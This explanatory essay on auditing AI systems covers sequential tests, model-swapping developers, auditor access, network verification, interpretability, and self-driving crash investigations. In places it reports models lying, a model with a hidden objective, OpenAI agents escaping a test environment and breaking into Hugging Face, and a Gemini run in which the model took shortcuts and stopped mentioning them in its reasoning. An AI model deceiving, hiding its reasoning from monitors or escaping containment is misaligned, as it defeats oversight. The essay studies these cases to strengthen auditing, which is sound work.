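An auditor who is looking for failures rather than estimating average performance usually follows hunches and tests where the system seems weakest. Ordinary statistical methods aren't valid for this kind of audit, because the tests are not a representative sample and the auditor can choose to stop when the results look bad. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets against the system.

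Suppose a company says that its system is right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable subgroup. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and suspects that some subgroup gets only 70%. After each test, the auditor's money changes by the factor

(chance of this result at 70%) / (chance of this result at 90%)

A wrong answer triples the money (0.3/0.1), and a right answer reduces it to 78% (0.7/0.9). If the company's claim is true, an auditor starting with one unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, no matter how the auditor picks the subgroups or when the auditor stops. Three wrong answers in a row give 27 units, which is enough to reject the claim at the usual 5% level. In the researchers' experiments, audits of this kind sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 tests.

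Passing an audit proves less than failing one, because a single bad subgroup shows that the system is not robust, while an auditor who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues run a second set of bets on the claim that this particular auditor's strategy will find a bad subgroup. Rejecting that claim means that the system passed this audit. They prove that it also means there is no bad subgroup, but only if the strategy is certain to eventually find any that exists, and only as the number of tests grows without limit. A handful of experts trying whatever occurs to them would not meet the first condition.

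### A developer who adapts to the audit

The methods so far assume that the model the auditor queries is the one the public gets. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its setting, the developer first says what class of model it uses, such as decision trees. The auditor sends queries and records the answers. The developer may then switch to any other model in the class, but the new model must give the same answers to those queries because the auditor could send them again.

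How much the audit proves then depends on how flexible the class is. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off between $0 and $1,048,576. Each query can halve the range of possible cut-offs, so 20 queries locate the cut-off to within a dollar, and the lender has almost no room to change its rule without contradicting an answer. If the lender instead uses a table with a separate decision for each whole-dollar income in that range, 20 queries fix only 20 entries, and the lender can still change more than a million others.

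A very flexible neural network is closer to a lookup table. Godinot and colleagues prove that if a class of models can reproduce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries protects better against a switch of models after the audit than picking them at random, because each answer gives no information about any other. A similar result holds for classes that can reproduce any pattern with a limited number of errors. In experiments on common models for tabular data, those with more capacity to fit arbitrary patterns also left more room for a switch.

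This does not contradict Hartmann and colleagues. They can learn a lot from 144 answers by using stand-ins because the audited model stays the same and treats similar comments similarly. A developer who replaces the model after the audit can break that pattern.

In *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026), the question is how much room remains after an audit of a given size. The measure is the gap between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision. If the company can use any model that agrees with the audited answers, the gap can always grow by at least

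(N − B) / s

where N is the number of people whose decisions could widen the gap if they changed, B is the number the auditor checked, and s is the size of the larger group. With two groups of 5,000 and N equal to 5,000, an audit of 1,000 people would leave room for the gap to grow by 80 percentage points. More checks shrink the room steadily, but the bound reaches zero only when the auditor has checked as many people as there are decisions that matter.

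That figure describes the worst case, in which the company doesn't care whether its decisions make business sense. When Verma and colleagues tried logistic regression and neural networks on real records, including the COMPAS data, the simulated companies achieved less manipulation than the bound allows. Larger audits reduced the possible manipulation further but did not remove it.

Auditors can respond to the risk that a company will replace its model after the audit by continuing to check it. The company can match a new model only to answers it knows the auditor has, so it would have no complete set to match if the auditor kept making random checks on live decisions. An auditor with inside access could instead record a digital fingerprint of the weights and confirm that the same file is running. Godinot and colleagues say they hope to show that regulators should get more than query access.

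The result also gives simple models an advantage even if nobody reads them. If a company has committed to using a short rule list, a few hundred answers eliminate most of the alternatives. But the auditor needs some way to confirm that the company uses one.

### What inside access adds

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because this could expose trade secrets or personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors lose without this access and whether more queries or computing power can make up for the loss. In each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied how many queries the probe learned from, how large it was, and how many of the audited model's layers it could see.

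| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one internal layer |

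Seeing inside the model reduced the error in estimating the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

The second task simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite answer. An auditor who saw only a yes or a no did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50 however many queries the probe learned from. Seeing the raw score behind the answer raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, seeing the last internal layer as well added another 0.06, and seeing the first internal layer added another 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input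 and retains information about which input the model received. With all three, the average AUC was still only about 0.69, which is far from reliable detection.

Lie detection was the clearest case of labelled data partly replacing access to a model's internals. The probes reached an average AUC of 0.92 with 100 labelled conversations and one internal layer, 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could therefore offset some of the loss by supplying more conversations. Access to more layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

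But the probes were trained on only one kind of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. When models lied by changing their normal answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did slightly worse than chance. Training on more conversations tended to make this worse, possibly because the probes were detecting the effects of the instruction. This is a serious weakness, since an auditor is unlikely to have labelled examples of the lies that matter most.

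The first two tasks used tiny networks with five inputs, so their exact numbers are weak evidence about commercial systems. The researchers also did not test access to the weights or to training data, which a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues suggests can matter a great deal. In this auditing game, teams examined a language model with a hidden objective, an aim that it had acquired in training and did not reveal. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to queries did not.

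This is direct evidence that inside access can reveal something that questioning misses. But a comparison between a few teams can't separate the effect of access from the teams' skill, or show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. It would be useful to know which did, because a company might be willing to show an auditor only one of them. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internal activity did only slightly better than those that used its text.

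Auditors rarely get to choose how much access they have. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

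### Proving that a network follows a rule

An auditor who has a network's weights can sometimes prove that it obeys a rule for every input in some range. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and they trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

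Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out a bad response between the tested points. They wrote a program that searches for an input that breaks a given rule. If the program exhausts the possibilities without finding one, the rule holds for every input in the range searched.

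The difficulty comes from the networks' 300 internal nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and passes on

max(0, x)

so it is "off" when the sum is negative and "on" when it is positive. If the auditor knew which nodes were on, the network would reduce to a simple linear formula, which standard software can check quickly. But 300 nodes can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The program avoids trying them all. It starts with values that break some of the nodes' on-off rules, repairs them one at a time, and considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only when a node keeps causing trouble. Often it had to do this for only about a tenth of the nodes before the rest were settled.

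| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1; violations in 35 |
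| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violation found |

The violation in the last row confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network to fix it. They accepted the 35 violations in the third row because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and a plane that has already started to turn may reasonably keep turning. The third-row rule poorly described what people wanted.

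Katz and colleagues could also prove that small disturbances to a particular input would not change the network's advice. For one test point, they proved that the advice would stay the same if no input value changed by more than 0.025 (on the network's own scale), but they found a disturbance within 0.05 that changed it. They could prove this for all inputs at once only on small networks.

These results are much stronger than any number of tests could give, but they have limits. The program used rounded arithmetic, and the researchers acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not fully guarantee its answers. The rules also cover only the advice, not whether planes following it will miss each other. Proving that would require a model of how the planes move, which the researchers left for later work.

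### Why proofs are hard to scale

Even for one small network, a proof can take a long time. The second rule in the table took about four and a half days of computing across the 41 networks for which the program proved it. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the input through the network and looking at the output. But finding a violation, or showing that none exists, can be as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

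Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take a puzzle with n conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, then a few nodes can compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Another node adds up the y values. The total can reach n only if some combination of true and false statements satisfies every condition. A program that could quickly check any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that does so for all large puzzles.

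This concerns the worst case, and real networks may be easier. Verification tools can handle much larger networks now than in 2017, mostly to check whether small disturbances to a given image could change its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the ACAS Xu approach to convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. But each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights, assuming its nodes are spread evenly over its six internal layers. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super driving model has about 34 billion, more than two million times as many.

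Besides size, a second obstacle is that the rule being checked must be stated in terms of the network's inputs. Each ACAS Xu input is a quantity with a clear meaning, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is near and directly ahead" as a few inequalities. A rule for a driving network might be "if there is a pedestrian in the road, brake", but the network's input is a grid of pixel brightnesses. To check the rule, the verifier needs a mathematical description of all the images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write inequalities on pixels that include people in wheelchairs, people in raincoats and people half hidden by vans, but exclude statues and posters. Such inequalities would themselves detect pedestrians, which would largely remove the need for a neural network to do it.

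Auditors can take a photograph labelled "pedestrian" and prove that no slight change to its pixels would alter the network's answer. The proof covers some kinds of tampering and sensor noise. But if the pedestrian takes half a step to the left, many pixels change by a large amount, and the proof no longer applies.

Another option is to verify only the part of a driving system that receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Rules about positions and speeds are easy to state, but the proof then depends on the perception system producing an accurate list, as it does for Mobileye's formulas.

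### Reading a network's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Their most ambitious aim is to make an unreadable model readable, but two of the leading laboratories have moved away from it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly been trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into meaningful components, and it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

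Lindsey writes that researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms but are having more success translating its internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, and investigators use them after incidents to examine what was happening inside a model when it did something wrong. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

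This makes internal activity more useful to an auditor for raising suspicions than for dismissing them. If a tool indicates that a model is distinguishing a test from real use, the auditor can change the test and see whether the model behaves differently. If the tool finds nothing, it may have missed a problem, as the lie-detecting probes did with unfamiliar lies. The auditor would need to know how often the tool misses that kind of problem, and for rare problems there may be few known cases to measure this on.

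### Reading what a model writes

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives auditors something much easier to read than internal activity. This text sometimes includes an explicit plan to cheat on a task. But, as with the reasons that NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes out, it may omit some of what affected the answer.

Lindsey thinks written reasoning is becoming a worse source of evidence, because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down as they improve. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A program could check GPT-6 Astra's reports on the stroke models, so that work did not depend on trusting its reasoning, but many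 questions about a model's motives cannot be checked this way.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

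The model's reasoning would have misled anyone who relied on it to track shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. Someone reading its reasoning would have seen about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and might have concluded that the problem was getting slightly better.

The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But the penalty in this run was an accident, so an auditor relying on a model's reasoning would want to see the training records as well as the policy.

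## Self-driving cars: what crash records and approval audits establish

Nobody can yet prove that a driving network will brake for every pedestrian, but after a crash, investigators can use the car's extensive records of what it detected and did to work out what went wrong. How much they can learn depends on which steps of the decision the car recorded and whether the company hands the records over.

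### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Uber to play back the recorded data and built a timeline from it.

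| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
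| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of driving along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object that was standing still, or as a vehicle or bicycle heading up the next lane. Her positions over those few seconds would have shown that she was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

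At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her, and at 1.2 seconds it was too late to do so. The system then applied a separate rule for emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Under this rule, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently.

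If the system still could not avoid a crash within those limits after the second had passed, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked up about a second before the crash. She took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

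The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

### Rules that anyone at Uber could have read

Most of the faults in this timeline were explicit design choices. Engineers chose to discard an object's history when its label changed, to treat unknown objects as stationary, to assign no goal to people away from crosswalks, and to delay braking by one second. An auditor with the design documents could have found each one without understanding a neural network.

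The discarded history may have made the difference between a crash and a near miss. At speed v, with braking that builds up at rate j until it reaches b, a car needs a distance of

v·t − j·t³/6 + (v − j·t²/2)²/(2b), where t = b/j

to stop. Uber's limits were b = 7 m/s² and j = 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. At the car's speed of 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s), the stopping distance comes to about 42 metres. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system expected her to continue along the next lane. If it had predicted her path correctly at that point, it would have had just enough room to stop within its own limits, assuming that the brakes responded immediately.

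The braking rules also affected the impact speed. Uber later dropped the one-second delay and raised the limit on jerk (j), the rate at which deceleration changes, to 20 m/s³. By a similar calculation, if the car had started braking under those rules 1.2 seconds before impact, with deceleration still capped at 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph instead of 39.

The changing labels are harder to explain. The timeline records each label the perception system assigned, but not why it classified the same woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle the next. The NTSB connects the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian with a design that did not account for jaywalkers. To learn more, an investigator would have to study the classifier and its training examples. But perception software will always mislabel some objects, and a better rule for handling changed labels would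 have made these mistakes much less dangerous.

The crash is only limited evidence for the value of readable logic, because Uber's engineers could read these rules and had left them in place. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division lacked mechanisms for assessing risk and staff with a background in safety management. The division had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

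The fleet's earlier record gave little warning either. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Other vehicles had hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car had struck something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. (In the parked-car incident, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.)

### A pedestrian that Cruise's car lost

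Five years later, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing against the signal. As she walked through the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane before the car reached her. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The car's forecasts for her and for a human-driven Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the system did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

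The Cruise car stopped tracking her reliably about a second later. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, which it treated as a possible person.

The car's worst decision came after the impact, when it had stopped with the woman underneath. Its collision detector classified the event as a side impact, and a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, but her body made a wheel spin, and the system stopped the car because it detected a problem with its movement. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the system detected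 her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

As in Tempe, the car applied a written procedure to a wrong account of the scene. Pulling over might be reasonable after another car scrapes the side of a robotaxi. Koopman argues that the procedure was also bad in itself, because a car that has probably just hit someone and then lost track of them should wait for a person to approve any further movement. Remote staff connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

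Koopman also points out that accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk appears to conflict with California's rules of the road. A readable check of the car's actions against those rules could have flagged this even if nobody understood how the learned prediction worked.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so an audit that checked only whether each component met its specification might have passed this car. Koopman attributes the crash to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the system worked as designed but the design was inadequate for the situation.

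### What Cruise left out

Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise played or tried to play a full video of the crash at those meetings, but at three of them poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's representatives did not point out the dragging. Employees said they did discuss the dragging fully that day with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, which saw the video without connection problems. With the other officials, the company had meant to let the "video speak for itself", and its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

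That account comes from lawyers hired by Cruise and General Motors. They had unlimited access to staff and documents and interviewed 88 people, but they did not interview the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report to influence their investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

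Regulators could have learned about the dragging from a complete video, without access to the driving software. Exponent needed far more to explain why it happened, including the system's predictions, its tracking data and the output of its collision detector.

### The same timeline for an end-to-end car

Investigators could write both timelines because the cars' software had separate parts that passed labels, positions and predicted paths to one another. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) note in a review that end-to-end learning is becoming the main approach to planning a car's path.

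If the car had used a fully end-to-end network, most of the Tempe table would be blank. The record would contain the camera images, the car's speed and its planned path at each moment. Investigators could see that the planned path went straight on until 1.2 seconds before impact, but not whether the network had misclassified the woman as a vehicle, classified her correctly but predicted that she would stop, or failed to detect her.

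Many end-to-end systems fall between these extremes because their developers also train them to produce readable outputs, as Waymo does.

| What the car can log | Separate modules | End-to-end, with readable side outputs | End-to-end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, speed, planned path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labels and positions of objects | Yes, and the planner works from them | Yes, but the planner may not rely on them | No |
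| Predicted paths of other road users | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Which rule triggered or blocked an action | Yes, where the rules are written by hand | Only for rules outside the network | Only for rules outside the network |

The middle column can mislead if a network's display shows a box labelled "pedestrian" but the car's path is computed from other internal signals. The log will then make it look as if the car detected the person but did not respond, when the box and the path may be largely unrelated.

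Investigators of a crash involving an end-to-end system could run experiments instead. They could feed the recorded scene back into the same network with the bicycle removed, or with the woman on a crosswalk, and see whether it planned to brake. If it did so only when the bicycle was gone, they would have good evidence that the bicycle had kept it from braking. This would show what the outcome depended on, which a list of labels does not. But the experiment requires the original sensor data, the exact weights that were running in the car, and a simulator that can alter a scene realistically, and normally only the company has all three.

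Tesla and Wayve, a British company that also trains a single network to drive, argue that engineers cannot specify in advance everything that matters about a scene. A list of labelled boxes leaves out a pedestrian's posture or a driver's hesitation, but a network trained as a whole can learn to use such cues. The companies also expect these networks to improve with more data and to adapt to new cities without the detailed maps that Uber's system needed for every route.

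The Tempe crash is a good example for advocates of end-to-end networks. Uber's sensors had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but a hand-written rule about labels discarded most of that information. A network trained end to end would not have had that rule, though it could have learned something equally bad.

The same crash also shows the advantage of separate modules, because once investigators had found the rule, Uber could change it. Engineers can't remove a fault from an end-to-end network so directly. They have to retrain the network or add a restriction around it, and retraining may alter behaviour that was previously fine. The choice therefore depends partly on whether end-to-end networks reduce mistakes enough to outweigh the added difficulty of diagnosing each one. No public evidence isolates this, including Waymo's low crash rate, which comes from a system that is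 trained end to end and also produces readable objects.

### Cars that give reasons

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have tried to keep a learned planner while adding explanations that determine what it does. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

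CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and converts the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner has to use those concepts when it chooses a path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes labelled with concepts, and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. As in the bird classifier that compares image patches with stored examples, the readable part is a real step in the calculation.

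*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two tests with a safety driver at the wheel. In the first, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers took the cone away, and the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one.

In the second test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but CW-Net showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis found that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. An auditor who watched only the car's behaviour would have counted every stop as a success. This is a strong argument for examining how the planner makes decisions, although a log of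 which system applied the brakes would have revealed the same problem.

Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts. That makes them a much better basis for trust than explanations produced afterwards. In the cone test, however, CW-Net showed which concept caused the stop but not why an empty road had triggered it, which Tomov attributes to the training data. Each concept is a number that the network learned to compute, and it may carry information that its name doesn't suggest. "Close to cyclist" might respond partly to narrow streets. An auditor could test for this by setting the concept to zero in a recorded scene and checking whether the car still slows down, then changing the width of the street and checking whether the concept changes.

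The explanations helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour, and they also helped participants in larger online studies based on situations recorded in Las Vegas. Most experiments with explanations have had less encouraging results, perhaps because people in these studies were trying to anticipate a machine's failures rather than solve a problem alongside it. But the road tests used an early experimental planner that Tomov says had "notable gaps", so there may have been more failures to reveal than in a finished product. Tomov reports that CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1% in benchmarks.

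NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which can express far more than a fixed list of concepts but may not match the computation that produced the car's planned path. Even if the model outputs that it is slowing for a pedestrian and the car slows, the network might have responded to a shadow and then generated the most likely explanation for slowing on that street.

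An auditor could check the model's stated reason by removing the pedestrian from the recording. If the car still slows, the reason was wrong or incomplete. The auditor could also replace the stated reason with "the road is clear" before the model produces its path. If the path doesn't change, the stated reason has little influence on it. Because Alpamayo's weights are public, outsiders can run both tests without NVIDIA's help. The results would apply only to the published model, so a carmaker that had adapted it would need to repeat the tests.

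### What the UN rules require

Approval is meant to find problems before they cause a crash. On June 24, 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully self-driving cars, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Many countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle rules. The forum adopted two parallel texts because some countries approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

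The rules have five main parts:

- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and controlling hazards throughout the product's life, and auditors must examine it.
- It must present a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk.
- It must test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
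- It must monitor the cars in service and report on how they perform.
- Each car must carry a recorder that stores data relevant to safety.

Driverless cars are held to the standard of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. That standard is stricter than the average driver's record but less precise, though it can still be quite clear when applied to a single event. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating, so Cruise's car fell short of the standard in that respect.

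The drafters chose not to rely on a fixed driving test. A representative of Japan, who co-chairs the group that wrote the rules, said they depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report quoted in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). There is good reason for this choice, because a manufacturer that knows the test can train its network to pass it without making the network drive well in other situations. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from an intergovernmental transport body with 69 member countries, warns about this kind of overfitting and recommends that authorities keep changing and randomising the test scenarios.

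The disadvantage is that the audit depends heavily on the auditor's judgment. Suppose a safety case claims that a car will not hit people who cross the road outside crosswalks. The manufacturer might divide this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects people 80 metres away in the dark, that it keeps tracking them if its software reclassifies them, and that it brakes in time. Each claim would need evidence, such as track tests with dummies or thousands of simulated crossings. An auditor would have to judge whether the smaller claims together establish the larger one, whether the evidence supports them, and whether the simulation is realistic enough.

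An audit of this kind would probably have found some of the problems at Uber. Any competent auditor of the management system would have noticed that nobody was properly assessing risks or checking whether operators watched the road. Uber would have had to address jaywalkers in a safety case. It is much less certain that an auditor would have asked what happened to an object's history when its label changed, because that question looks obvious only in hindsight. The Cruise crash would have been harder still to anticipate, although an auditor could reasonably have asked how the car checked that nobody was underneath it before it moved off.

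### Does anyone examine the network?

None of the five main requirements obliges an auditor to work out how a neural network reaches its decisions. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the summary of the global version, lists management, validation, documentation and monitoring. An auditor may still examine the network indirectly. For example, if a safety case relies on the claim that the training data included enough wheelchair users, the auditor can ask to see how the company counted them. But a network that nobody can interpret can be approved if the supporting argument and evidence are good enough.

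Another UN group is working on the risks of AI in vehicles. Its draft catalogue of April 2026 lists 23, including "blackbox behaviour", tests that cover too little, and roads that come to differ from the training data, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A companion draft covers end-to-end systems and notes that existing rules may need to be revisited to address testing and updating AI. Britain proposed adding organisational risks, such as letting the people who develop a system also verify it. These documents are meant to inform regulators and do not add requirements for manufacturers.

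Auditors also lack settled instructions on what evidence to accept. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is supposed to make countries apply the rules consistently, but the forum is not expected to vote on it until March 2027. Until then, two authorities could reasonably demand quite different evidence from the same manufacturer.

The ITF wants more transparency than the UN rules seem to require. It recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, and says this ensures that known risks do not come back. Explanations alone cannot ensure that. CW-Net identified the imaginary stopped vehicle, but somebody still had to correct the planner and check that the correction worked. The ITF's recommendations on data are more convincing. It wants companies to report incidents and the distances their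 cars drive, and thinks near misses may also be worth reporting. A near miss like Motional's with the cyclist can reveal a fault before it injures anyone.

Europe's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including documentation, record-keeping and transparency, but Fernández Llorca explains that they apply to vehicles only through separate vehicle legislation, which lawmakers have to amend. The requirements also depend on whether something counts as a "safety component", a term machinery law uses for parts a machine could run without, such as an emergency stop. In a self-driving car, nearly everything that matters for safety is also needed to make the car drive, so it is unclear which parts regulators should count as safety components.

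### Finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix

When a fault appears after approval, the usual remedy in the United States is a recall. For software, the company normally files a formal defect report with the federal regulator and sends an update to the cars. Someone then has to confirm that the update works.

Uber's repairs after the Tempe crash are unusually well documented. The company changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. At the NTSB's request, Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross the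 car's path, and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

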